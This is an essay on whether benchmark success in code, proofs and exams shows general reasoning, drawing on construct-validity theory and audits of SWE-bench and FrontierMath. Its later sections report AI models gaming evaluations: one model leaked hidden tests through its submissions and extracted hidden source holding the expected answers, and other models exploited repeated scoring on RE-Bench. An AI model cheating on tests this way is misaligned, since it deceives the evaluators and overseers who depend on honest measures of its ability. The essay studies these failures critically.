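# Does success on coding, theorem-proving and licensing-exam benchmarks show general reasoning competence?

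## The tests and the inference drawn from them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most current benchmarks test large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right, and on many tests of programming, mathematics and professional knowledge it is now close to the maximum. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. At least one of the three companies had passed 80% on 27 of them, and most of the rest were less than a year old. Scores in mathematics have risen especially fast. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an account of the MathArena evaluation project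 at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest for school students. The best model available before the 2025 contest scored just below 5% on that year's problems.

Many people take success on coding, theorem-proving and licensing-exam benchmarks as a sign that AI systems reason well in general. Whether that inference is sound depends partly on what the tests require and how answers are marked.

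### Four kinds of test

Coding tests judge a program by running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early and simple example, HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. One problem asks the model to write a function, `incr_list`, that returns a list with every element increased by 1, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. A grading program then runs the model's function on several inputs (7.7 tests per problem, on average) and checks the outputs. Chen and colleagues preferred this to comparing the model's text with a reference solution, because many different programs do the same job. They found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

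In mathematics, the tests that are easiest to grade ask for a final answer and ignore the working. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes one such question: if a > 1, what is the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x? The answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. A model might instead write √(a − 3/4) − 1/2, which is the same quantity, so the grader cannot simply compare characters. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that turns the model's answer into an algebraic expression and checks whether it equals the answer key. A language model also judges the answer separately, and a person reviews the answer when the two disagree. These checks cover only the final answer, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as a careful derivation.

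Proofs are different because every step has to be judged. One way to do this is to have the proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check each step. Such a proof is called a formal proof. For example, suppose the theorem is that for any whole number n there is a prime number larger than n. Lean displays the goal and the facts established so far, and the prover enters a command, such as one that lets p stand for the smallest prime factor of n! + 1 (where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). Lean updates the display, and the prover then has to show that p is larger than n, because otherwise p would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore divide 1. A core component of Lean called the kernel verifies the whole proof, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The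 kernel only verifies a proof of the statement as written in Lean, which may not quite match the original problem. For MathArena's Lean benchmark, a language model translates each statement and a human expert checks the translation.

The other way is to have experts grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Balunovic and colleagues had graders write a marking scheme with points for partial progress, then had two judges independently mark each anonymized solution. This is slow, and language models have begun to do some of the grading, with mixed results. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that on the 2026 USA Olympiad, GPT-5.4's marks almost exactly matched those of the human reviewers, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave its own solutions 85.7% and the human reviewers gave them 74.4%.

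Doctors, lawyers and accountants take licensing exams before they may practise, and researchers give models the same or similar questions. A simple medical question might describe a young man with fever and nausea whose pain began around the navel and has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, then ask for the most likely diagnosis. The candidate chooses from a list of five conditions, and the answer key lists appendicitis as correct. Some exams also include essays, which human examiners mark.

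These tests all consist of well-specified problems, meaning that someone has fixed the statement, the concepts and the criterion for success before the solver begins. Such problems can still be extremely hard, as Olympiad questions show.

Scores on these tests often belong to a model together with its harness, the software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and manages its working memory. On the Lean benchmark, for example, MathArena lets models run Lean code, search its libraries and store intermediate results on a scratchpad. *Beyond Benchmarks* also reports that a DeepSeek model working inside a harness scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam competition, an undergraduate proof contest. That score would have ranked among the top three human participants, but it is weak evidence of how the same model would do with a single attempt and no help.

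### Why code and proof became the favoured measures

The most obvious reason for using these tests is that they are easy to grade. A computer can run a test suite or check a Lean proof without an expert, and it will reach the same verdict each time. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a machine can check many at once, the check closely tracks quality, and a grader can rank solutions from better to worse. The fifth is less common, but Wei claims that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. He has not counted, but his claim fits the experience of people who have tried to do without automatic grading. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First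 Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research. They explain that a human expert must grade the answers, and that a typical mathematician might produce only a few such questions a year. They declined to call the set a benchmark, partly because ten questions are too few.

Commercial interest probably also influences which benchmarks companies use. Deveci and Ataman found that since 2023 the three companies had taken up many new benchmarks in programming and mathematics but none in reading comprehension or commonsense reasoning. They suggest that demand for coding products partly explains this.

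A further reason is that a program that grades a test can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and receives a numerical reward for each, and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program supplies the reward by checking correctness. The paper lists mathematics, code with unit tests and proof checking among the suitable domains.

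DeepSeek's method shows how this works. For each question, the model of Guo and colleagues wrote 16 attempts. A program rewarded each attempt for correctness (a matching final answer or, for code, success on test cases) and for keeping to the required format. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

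Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and that the reward depends only on correctness, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The reasoning that leads to the answer is not graded. During training, the model's first-try accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest scored on final answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

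Developers can train models on a large scale with problems like these because no human needs to mark the answers. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a training run on 40,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 or 0, and 24,000 programming problems, with a reward equal to the fraction of tests that the program passed. Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, on about 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had produced from about one million problems in ordinary language. Guo and colleagues report that dependable rewards are difficult to construct for writing. Where they lacked a reliable signal, they used human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

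Developers can therefore train models most effectively on the tasks that are easiest to test. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that benchmarks "often drift toward what is easiest to grade". Better general reasoning would be expected to produce high scores on code and proof, but so would an enormous amount of practice on checkable problems, and the scores alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### From a score to general reasoning competence

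General reasoning competence is the ability to reason well across many domains and on unfamiliar kinds of task, at the level of people who do such work. No benchmark in code or proof measures that directly. To get from the score to the competence, one needs three premises:

- Premise 1: The score is accurate, so the system does solve tasks of the tested kind by sound steps.
- Premise 2: What solves those tasks also solves reasoning tasks in other domains and of unfamiliar kinds.
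- Premise 3: Solving set tasks represents, or brings with it, the rest of what practitioners do, including framework creation.

Premise 1 can fail even when the score is perfect. A version of `incr_list` could pass its handful of tests and still break on an empty list, or a model could recall an answer that it met in training. Premise 2 is about reach. A system that repairs Python code would also have to spot the flaw in an argument about a drug trial, or work through a type of puzzle that it has never met. (Specialists in testing would treat all of this as a matter of construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of a given ability.)

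Premise 3 depends on what practitioners do besides solving set problems. The most ambitious part is framework creation, which means devising a new body of definitions, questions and methods that others can use to state and solve problems. Other parts are more modest. For example, a doctor who runs a hospital ward where infections seem to be rising first has to choose the question, by deciding that the infections deserve her attention this month more than the staffing rota does. Then she has to frame it as a problem of hygiene, of antibiotic use or of how the ward counts its cases. If the existing categories hide the pattern, she may have to devise a new one, perhaps for infections that patients pick up during transfers. She must judge which of her findings are important enough to change how the ward works, and explain the result to nurses and managers who did not do the analysis. She also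 takes responsibility by putting her name to the recommendation and answering for it if patients come to harm. An exam question about the same ward would supply the patient, the relevant facts and five answers to choose from.

Some test builders acknowledge that they leave such things out. *Beyond Benchmarks* lists conjecturing and conveying ideas accurately among the abilities that MathArena does not yet cover. Abouzaid and colleagues say that their ten questions address only the "most well-specified" stage of research. These omissions do not refute Premise 3, which allows that solving set tasks may bring the other abilities with it. A defender could point out that a hard proof often depends on an intermediate statement or definition that the problem did not supply, so a system that can find such proofs has already done a little of what the theory-builder does. Evidence is needed to establish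 how far this ability extends.

Premises 2 and 3 are independent, as two imagined systems show. They are easy to confuse because both are claims that a system can do more than the test showed.

One of them, the Solver, correctly answers any set problem in number theory, contract law, epidemiology or a brand-new field, and gives sound reasons. But it never proposes a concept. If asked what epidemiologists should study next, it can only repeat what they are already studying. Premise 2 is true of the Solver and Premise 3 is false.

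The Specialist works only in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. It solves the set problems, and it also notices that several of them depend on a quantity nobody has named. It defines that quantity, which gives other mathematicians good questions to work on for a decade. It does no better than chance on a tenancy dispute. Premise 3 holds because, within the Specialist's field, problem solving comes with the rest of the practitioner's work, but Premise 2 fails.

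Premises 2 and 3 are separate as long as Premise 2 covers only tasks that someone else has set, with a test of success in place. Without that limit, devising a concept could count as another unfamiliar reasoning task, and Premise 2 would already include Premise 3. The distinction matters even if neither the Solver nor the Specialist exists, because it determines what a given result can support. If a model trained on code does well on legal problems, that is evidence for Premise 2, but the model could still be a Solver. A model that coins a fruitful definition in graph theory provides evidence for Premise 3, though it could still be a Specialist.

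### Who relies on the inference

Developers invite the inference when they announce new models, though they do not always state it in full. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) compared its system's result to a human medal. The system scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, with full marks on each problem it solved. Hubert and colleagues are more cautious in their later paper, where they present Olympiad contests as a step towards reasoning in open-ended settings but concede that the contests are not open-ended themselves. Guo and colleagues begin their report by calling general reasoning a formidable challenge for AI, then describe their main gains, which are on mathematics, coding contests and science questions.

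Forecasters face the same issue when they extend a curve of benchmark scores to estimate when AI will match people across most kinds of work. Unless they allow for it separately, they are assuming Premises 2 and 3. So are people who set safety thresholds for AI that does research, if they treat a score on set tasks as a measure of the ability to do the whole job. Several AI companies have policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model can carry out AI research largely by itself. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning assignments, might help determine when a model has reached that point. Fodor (2025) objects in *Line Goes Up?* that it covers only clearly defined coding tasks of modest size, which are quite different from an AI researcher's work.

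Fodor also disputes the wider inference, criticizing the World Economic Forum for concluding from benchmark results that language models had overtaken people on various cognitive tasks. He argues that this follows only if the benchmarks are unbiased and represent each whole task. Much of his evidence that models fall short comes from systems of GPT-4's generation or older, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do. But his condition on the inference applies however capable a model is.

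## Construct validity, or what makes a score evidence of an ability

Meeting Fodor's condition, that a benchmark be unbiased and represent the whole task, is a version of a problem that psychologists have worked on since the 1950s. They wanted to measure anxiety and intelligence, attributes that nobody can observe directly, from test scores and behaviour alone. Reasoning is also an attribute of this kind, which psychologists call a construct, hence the term "construct validity".

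A hypothetical coding benchmark can show how construct validity differs from other strengths of a test. The benchmark has 300 tasks from open-source software projects. Each task gives an AI system a repository (the files that make up a project) and a user's bug report. The system edits the code, and a grading program then runs tests the system has not seen to check that the bug is gone and the rest of the software still works. One system passes 270 tasks, or 90%.

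### Reliability and kinds of validity

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement gives much the same result. If three more runs give 89%, 90% and 91%, the repository score is reliable. But a system that had memorized the projects' published fixes would get equally steady scores. Researchers often confuse reliability with construct validity, according to Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019), although reliability is necessary but not sufficient for construct validity.

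Face validity means that a test appears, at first sight, to measure what it is meant to measure. The repository benchmark has high face validity because its bugs are real and programmers fix such bugs for a living.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks represent the full range of tasks it is meant to cover. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain that a tester establishes it by defining that range and then sampling from it systematically. If the range is "reported bugs in widely used Python projects", 300 tasks taken only from web-development libraries would be a poor sample because they would leave out scientific and database software.

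Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a later outcome. One could test it by comparing several systems' scores with the share of their bug fixes that project maintainers accept over the following six months. A high correlation would make the score useful even if nobody knew why it worked. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test might still predict something the employer does care about.

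Construct validity is needed when no outcome or range of tasks adequately defines what is being measured. Researchers can sample the tasks covered by "fixes reported bugs in Python projects," but nobody has a list of all reasoning tasks or an outcome that everyone accepts as the true measure of reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," so the same 90% score can be good evidence that a model fixes such bugs and poor evidence that it reasons well.

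### Three accounts

Theorists disagree about what justifies inferring an ability from a score. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three influential accounts and asks which suits large language models.

The oldest account is Cronbach and Meehl's. They held that explaining scientifically what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the interlocking system of laws a nomological network. Some laws connect constructs with each other, and at least some must connect constructs with things people can observe. The laws may be statistical.

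Cronbach and Meehl illustrate this with an imagined test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation shows only that X predicts sweating. If a researcher claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could reply that it may measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students might sweat more over exams. But X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The theory of anxiety predicts this pattern and the ambition theory does not, so the researcher can be more confident that X measures proneness to anxiety.

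A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the study may have been flawed. If systems with high repository scores did poorly on logic puzzles, researchers would have to decide whether the problem was the benchmark, the puzzles or their idea that one ability underlies both.

Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their intellectual work in school, the test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning. If it raises only the scores, the test is a poor measure. The same logic applies to reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trains a system on thousands of repository tasks and it also gets better at spotting flaws in drug trials. That would support reading the repository score as a measure of reasoning, whereas a rise in the repository score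 alone would count against that reading.

Researchers can sometimes put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. The square of a correlation gives the proportion of variation two measures share. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant to creativity, so at most 84% can reflect it. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a puzzle that partly measures creativity, a tentative lower limit on the share that reflects creativity is 0.60² = 36%. Researchers could do something similar with the repository benchmark by comparing its scores with how much of the projects' code each system can recite from memory.

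In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick shifted attention from the construct to the conclusions people draw from scores. Freiesleben describes him as holding that the ethical consequences of using a score also bear on its validity. If a hospital used the repository score to decide whether an AI system could edit its infusion pump software, the harm from a bad edit would be part of assessing the score's validity.

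Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, developed an approach in which anyone who wants to use a score first states the intended interpretation as a series of inferences from the observed performance to a conclusion or decision. The next step is to check that the series is complete and that each inference is plausible. For Kane, an interpretation is valid if it is clearly stated and appropriate evidence supports it.

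Critics think this makes validity too broad. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, namely what a score means and whether a particular use of it is defensible. The repository score might accurately measure bug-fixing and still be a bad reason to dismiss a team of programmers.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set a simpler and stricter standard. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validation research should therefore focus more on how the attribute produces the scores than on how it correlates with other attributes.

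Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, explains that without a causal condition, measurement would be just correlation, and everything would measure everything else to some extent. Newer AI systems, for example, tend to be better at most things, so their repository scores would probably correlate with their scores on logic puzzles, but so would their scores on a quiz about capital cities, which nobody would call a measure of reasoning. Borsboom also shows that it doesn't help to define intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures, because every test would then be valid, but only for its own construct.

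### Freiesleben's argument for networks

Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues that claims about what language models can do need Cronbach and Meehl's account because of how people understand such claims. When someone calls a colleague a sharp reasoner, listeners expect her to do well with mathematical problems and complicated legal cases, and perhaps to have a good memory too. They expect the same of an AI system described in those words, so researchers who use the words need evidence that the expectations are warranted. A developer could avoid needing this evidence by defining "reasoning" as success on a listed set of tasks, but few readers of a product announcement would understand the word that way.

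Freiesleben's next premise is that Borsboom's standard is too demanding for language models. It requires reasoning to exist inside the model and cause the scores. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but Freiesleben sees no convincing equivalent for reasoning. He thinks it would go too far to conclude that no benchmark measures reasoning in a model, because people find it useful to describe and predict what models do in terms of capabilities.

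A defender of the causal account can reply that being hard to meet does not make a standard wrong. A developer might train one system separately on every kind of test in the network, and its scores could show the same pattern as those of a system with a single broad ability. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom and colleagues' warning that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", and answers that if a causal structure does exist, systematic correlations should be among its effects, so looking for them is at least a necessary check. If no such structure exists, the correlations still partly justify using the vocabulary of human psychology.

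This answer may be enough for someone who wants to predict performance on tasks similar to those in the network. But Premise 2 also covers unfamiliar kinds of task, so it matters why the scores correlate. If they correlate only because of separate training on each known kind of task, they give no reason to expect success on a new kind.

Freiesleben argues, against Messick and Kane, that an account focused on the conclusions people draw from scores does little to clarify what "reasoning" means. He adds that Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. But a follower of Kane could reply that this makes it unnecessary to choose between the two approaches. Kane's procedure already requires a network when the conclusion names a construct like reasoning, and it also covers whether the score is good enough for the hospital to act on, which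 a network does not. Freiesleben largely grants this. He expects proponents of the network approach to borrow from Kane once legal and ethical uses of scores become more pressing, so he and Kane disagree mostly about what to work out first.

His last premise is that researchers can build the networks. Psychology's record is discouraging. Borsboom describes its networks as "nomological sketchwork", too vague to fix what a term means. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, leaving the construct validity of many popular measures unknown. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas running one more benchmark on the same model is easy. That removes a practical obstacle, but more data will not by itself make a vague theory precise.

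Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used model of human abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would first choose the network, then build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, such as completing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or solving a syllogism. A weighted average of the benchmark results would give the reasoning score. Researchers would then check that this score correlates with working memory, as the theory predicts, and not with emotional intelligence. A fuller check would cross several abilities with several test formats. Wherever the results did not fit, researchers would revise the benchmarks or the network. Under this scheme, the repository benchmark could be at most one component of a reasoning score.

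The theory describes people, which makes it difficult to apply to models. Freiesleben mentions studies that suggest a model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the tests are bad, or abilities that occur together in people don't in models, in which case the same test may not measure the same thing in both (a failure of measurement invariance). He would usually suspect the benchmarks first. That seems reasonable given how immature benchmark design is, but researchers who always blamed the benchmarks would never discover that the human theory was wrong for models.

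### What benchmark builders do in practice

Most benchmark builders are far from having a network of this kind. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to narrow these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers checked these by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

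The reviewers answered the same questions about each article, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 articles. Their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of all the articles (0.782 × 0.522) had a widely agreed definition. Reasoning was one of the most common targets, at 18.5% of benchmarks.

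Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. This count is generous because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% of articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so these figures don't show whether those are better or worse.

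A benchmark can be useful even when the argument for its validity is weak. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They want a clearer argument when people extend the interpretation of its scores to logical reasoning.

### From 90% of repository tasks to "the system reasons well"

Kane's method makes it possible to see how long that stretch is for the repository benchmark. He discusses inferences from a performance to a score, from the tasks in a test to others of the same kind, from the test to performance elsewhere, and from the score to a decision. Starting from "the system passes 90% of these repository tasks", one needs at least six steps to reach "the system reasons well":

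1. *A change that passes the tests really fixes the bug.* Programmers who know the projects should read a sample of the passing changes and look for faults that the tests missed. They should also read some failures, because a badly written test can reject a correct fix.

2. *The system would pass about 90% of other tasks of this kind.* This needs a representative sample, repeated runs and a margin of error. If the 300 tasks were a random sample, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 87% to 93%. Bugs from the same project tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

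3. *The system fixes bugs by working out what is wrong.* The evidence would include results on bugs that nobody had reported until after the system's training ended, and on altered versions of old ones. Someone should also check that the system could not simply look up the published fix.

4. *What solves these tasks also solves reasoning tasks in other domains and of unfamiliar kinds.* Here one needs results on, for example, contracts, drug trials and newly invented puzzles, from a system that has not had special practice on them. An experiment would be better still: train a model further on code alone and see whether its other scores rise.

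5. *The system can also do the parts of the work that nobody has set as a task.* Researchers could give it a broad aim, such as making a piece of software more dependable, and ask experienced engineers to judge which problems it chose to work on and how it framed them. For framework creation, they would need to see whether other people could use its new concepts to state and solve problems.

6. *It does all this as well as people who do such work.* Practitioners would have to attempt the same tasks with comparable time and tools. A score of 90% is unimpressive if the projects' own programmers would get 99%, and remarkable if they would get 60%.

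Steps 1 to 3 make up Premise 1, and steps 4 and 5 correspond to Premises 2 and 3. Step 6 comes from the definition of general reasoning competence. "The system" has to mean the same model in the same harness throughout.

If each of the six steps had a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the whole argument would have about a 53% chance (0.9⁶). But not everyone needs all six steps. Software developers who only want help with their bug reports can stop after step 2, provided that their bugs are of the kind the benchmark sampled.

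## Whether a high score shows that the tasks were solved by sound reasoning

Premise 1, which covers the first three of those steps, can fail in four ways. The grader may be faulty, the system may have seen the tasks in training (contamination), it may exploit the scoring rule, or it may reach a right answer through wrong steps. A faulty grader can make a system look worse than it is, while the other three make it look better.

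### Faulty graders

SWE-bench, released in 2023, closely resembles the repository benchmark imagined above. It takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Some of its hidden tests rejected correct fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had expert engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

That review missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks.

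In 35.5% of the tasks the tests were too narrow, because they required details that a correct solution need not have. For example, one task is to make a diagram-drawing tool use Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8% the tests were too wide, because they checked for things that weren't in the task description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the project's programmers had fixed at the same time.

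The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, and bad tests are one reason models fail, so bad tests are probably more common in this group than in the rest of the benchmark. The audit found about 82 tasks with bad tests, or 16% of the 500, though there may be more among the 362 tasks it didn't cover.

Faults like these limit what an honest solver can score. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, perhaps by requiring a function name that the description leaves out. A programmer who solves all 100 properly will pass 80. If a model scores 90, at least 10 of its passes came on the faulty tasks, and good programming alone does not explain them. The model may have guessed the names from conventions in the surrounding code, but it may also have seen the published fixes in training or found a way to read the hidden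 tests. A score of 90 is therefore a reason for suspicion, but a score of 75 does not rule out the same problem, because the model might have passed 60 sound tasks and 15 faulty ones.

If none of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty could be passed honestly, the highest honest score on SWE-bench Verified would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the total alone would not have aroused suspicion. Suspicion arose because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

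OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's review of the 731 public tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

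Some of the faults make the benchmark too easy. The engineers thought that 9.4% of the 731 tasks were faulty mainly because their tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The other faults affect about 25% of tasks and might cause correct work to fail, so an honest solver would score at most about 75%. The best models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This comparison is rough, since a model can sometimes infer a requirement that the description omits, but it suggests that some passes were not earned. More direct evidence comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, which reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

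Mathematical answer keys can also be wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems written by mathematicians and graded only on the final answer. In May 2026, a notice on the benchmark's web page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The page is run by the research organization Epoch AI. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed the next month, together 42% of the original 350. The corrections raised scores and left the models in broadly the same order, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary on the news-collecting site backlist. If so, the old scores had understated what the models could do. Errors in a benchmark make its scores less trustworthy without necessarily showing that the models are less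 capable.

### Contamination

One of the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved comes from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. To pass the tests, a solution needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. In its chain of thought, the steps a model writes out before answering, GPT-5.2 mentioned that such a parameter had perhaps been added around version 4.1 or 4.2. It had evidently learned this from material about later versions of Django.

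OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the details of each SWE-bench Verified task, including the official fix, and 15 turns of conversation to get another model to produce the same information. The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One AI judge rated how much each target revealed, and a second checked the cases where contamination looked strong to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three targets could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced both, including the line numbers of the change, when given only a task's identification number.

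This shows that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks. It is harder to establish how much that exposure raised their scores, because a model that can reproduce a fix from memory might also have been able to work it out. OpenAI reports evidence that exposure made success more likely, but it does not estimate what the scores would have been without it.

Altering the problems can help show whether a model solved them by sound reasoning. A child who has memorized that 5 boxes of 12 pencils hold 60 pencils, but doesn't understand multiplication, won't be able to work out how many erasers are in 7 boxes of 16. Fodor cites two such experiments. On SciEval, a science benchmark, GPT-4 answered 65% of the published physics questions correctly but only 26% of freshly generated ones. In the other experiment, ChatGPT's performance on arithmetic problems fell by 70% when researchers added irrelevant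 information.

Memorization is only one possible explanation for such drops. The generated questions may have been harder than the published ones, and a model that is misled by an irrelevant number may have learned, as many schoolchildren do, that every number in a question is needed to answer it. GPT-4 is also an old model by now. Altering numbers can also miss some contamination because, as Fodor points out, models can learn the form of a benchmark's questions as well as the answers, so entirely new problems are a better check.

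### Exploiting the scoring rule

A system can score well on tasks it has never seen by cheating. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better result. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one programming task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

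METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded those attempts. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

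The lowest figure may be too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. The highest figure includes credit for long pieces of engineering that the model did not do. The only way to learn what the model can do on those tasks is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

A model can exploit a scoring rule in less blatant ways than stealing the answer. In RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning assignments mentioned earlier, participants could submit preliminary solutions and see their scores. People had little time to do this within the eight-hour limit, but models could try many slightly different versions and keep the best one. Fodor adds that models sometimes ignored the instructions and still got good automatic scores, and that the researchers discovered this only because they also inspected the work by hand.

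### Right answers from wrong steps

A model can get the right answer for a bad reason even when the answer key is correct, the question is new and nobody cheats. If asked for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, it might extend the pattern in the first few sums (1, 4, 9 and 16) without proof and give the correct answer of 10,000. The same method would lead it to answer that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, which is true from 0 to 39 but false for 40.

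In early 2025, the best models did about as well as top human competitors in contests that ask only for a final answer, but models were far worse at writing proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six proof problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts at each. The four graders had each been on their country's International Mathematical Olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection. Two of them independently marked each problem out of 7, for a maximum total of 42.

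The updated version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 12.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0, and none of the other seven models averaged more than 2.0. Even the top four scores may be inflated, because all of those models except Gemini came out after the problems had become public.

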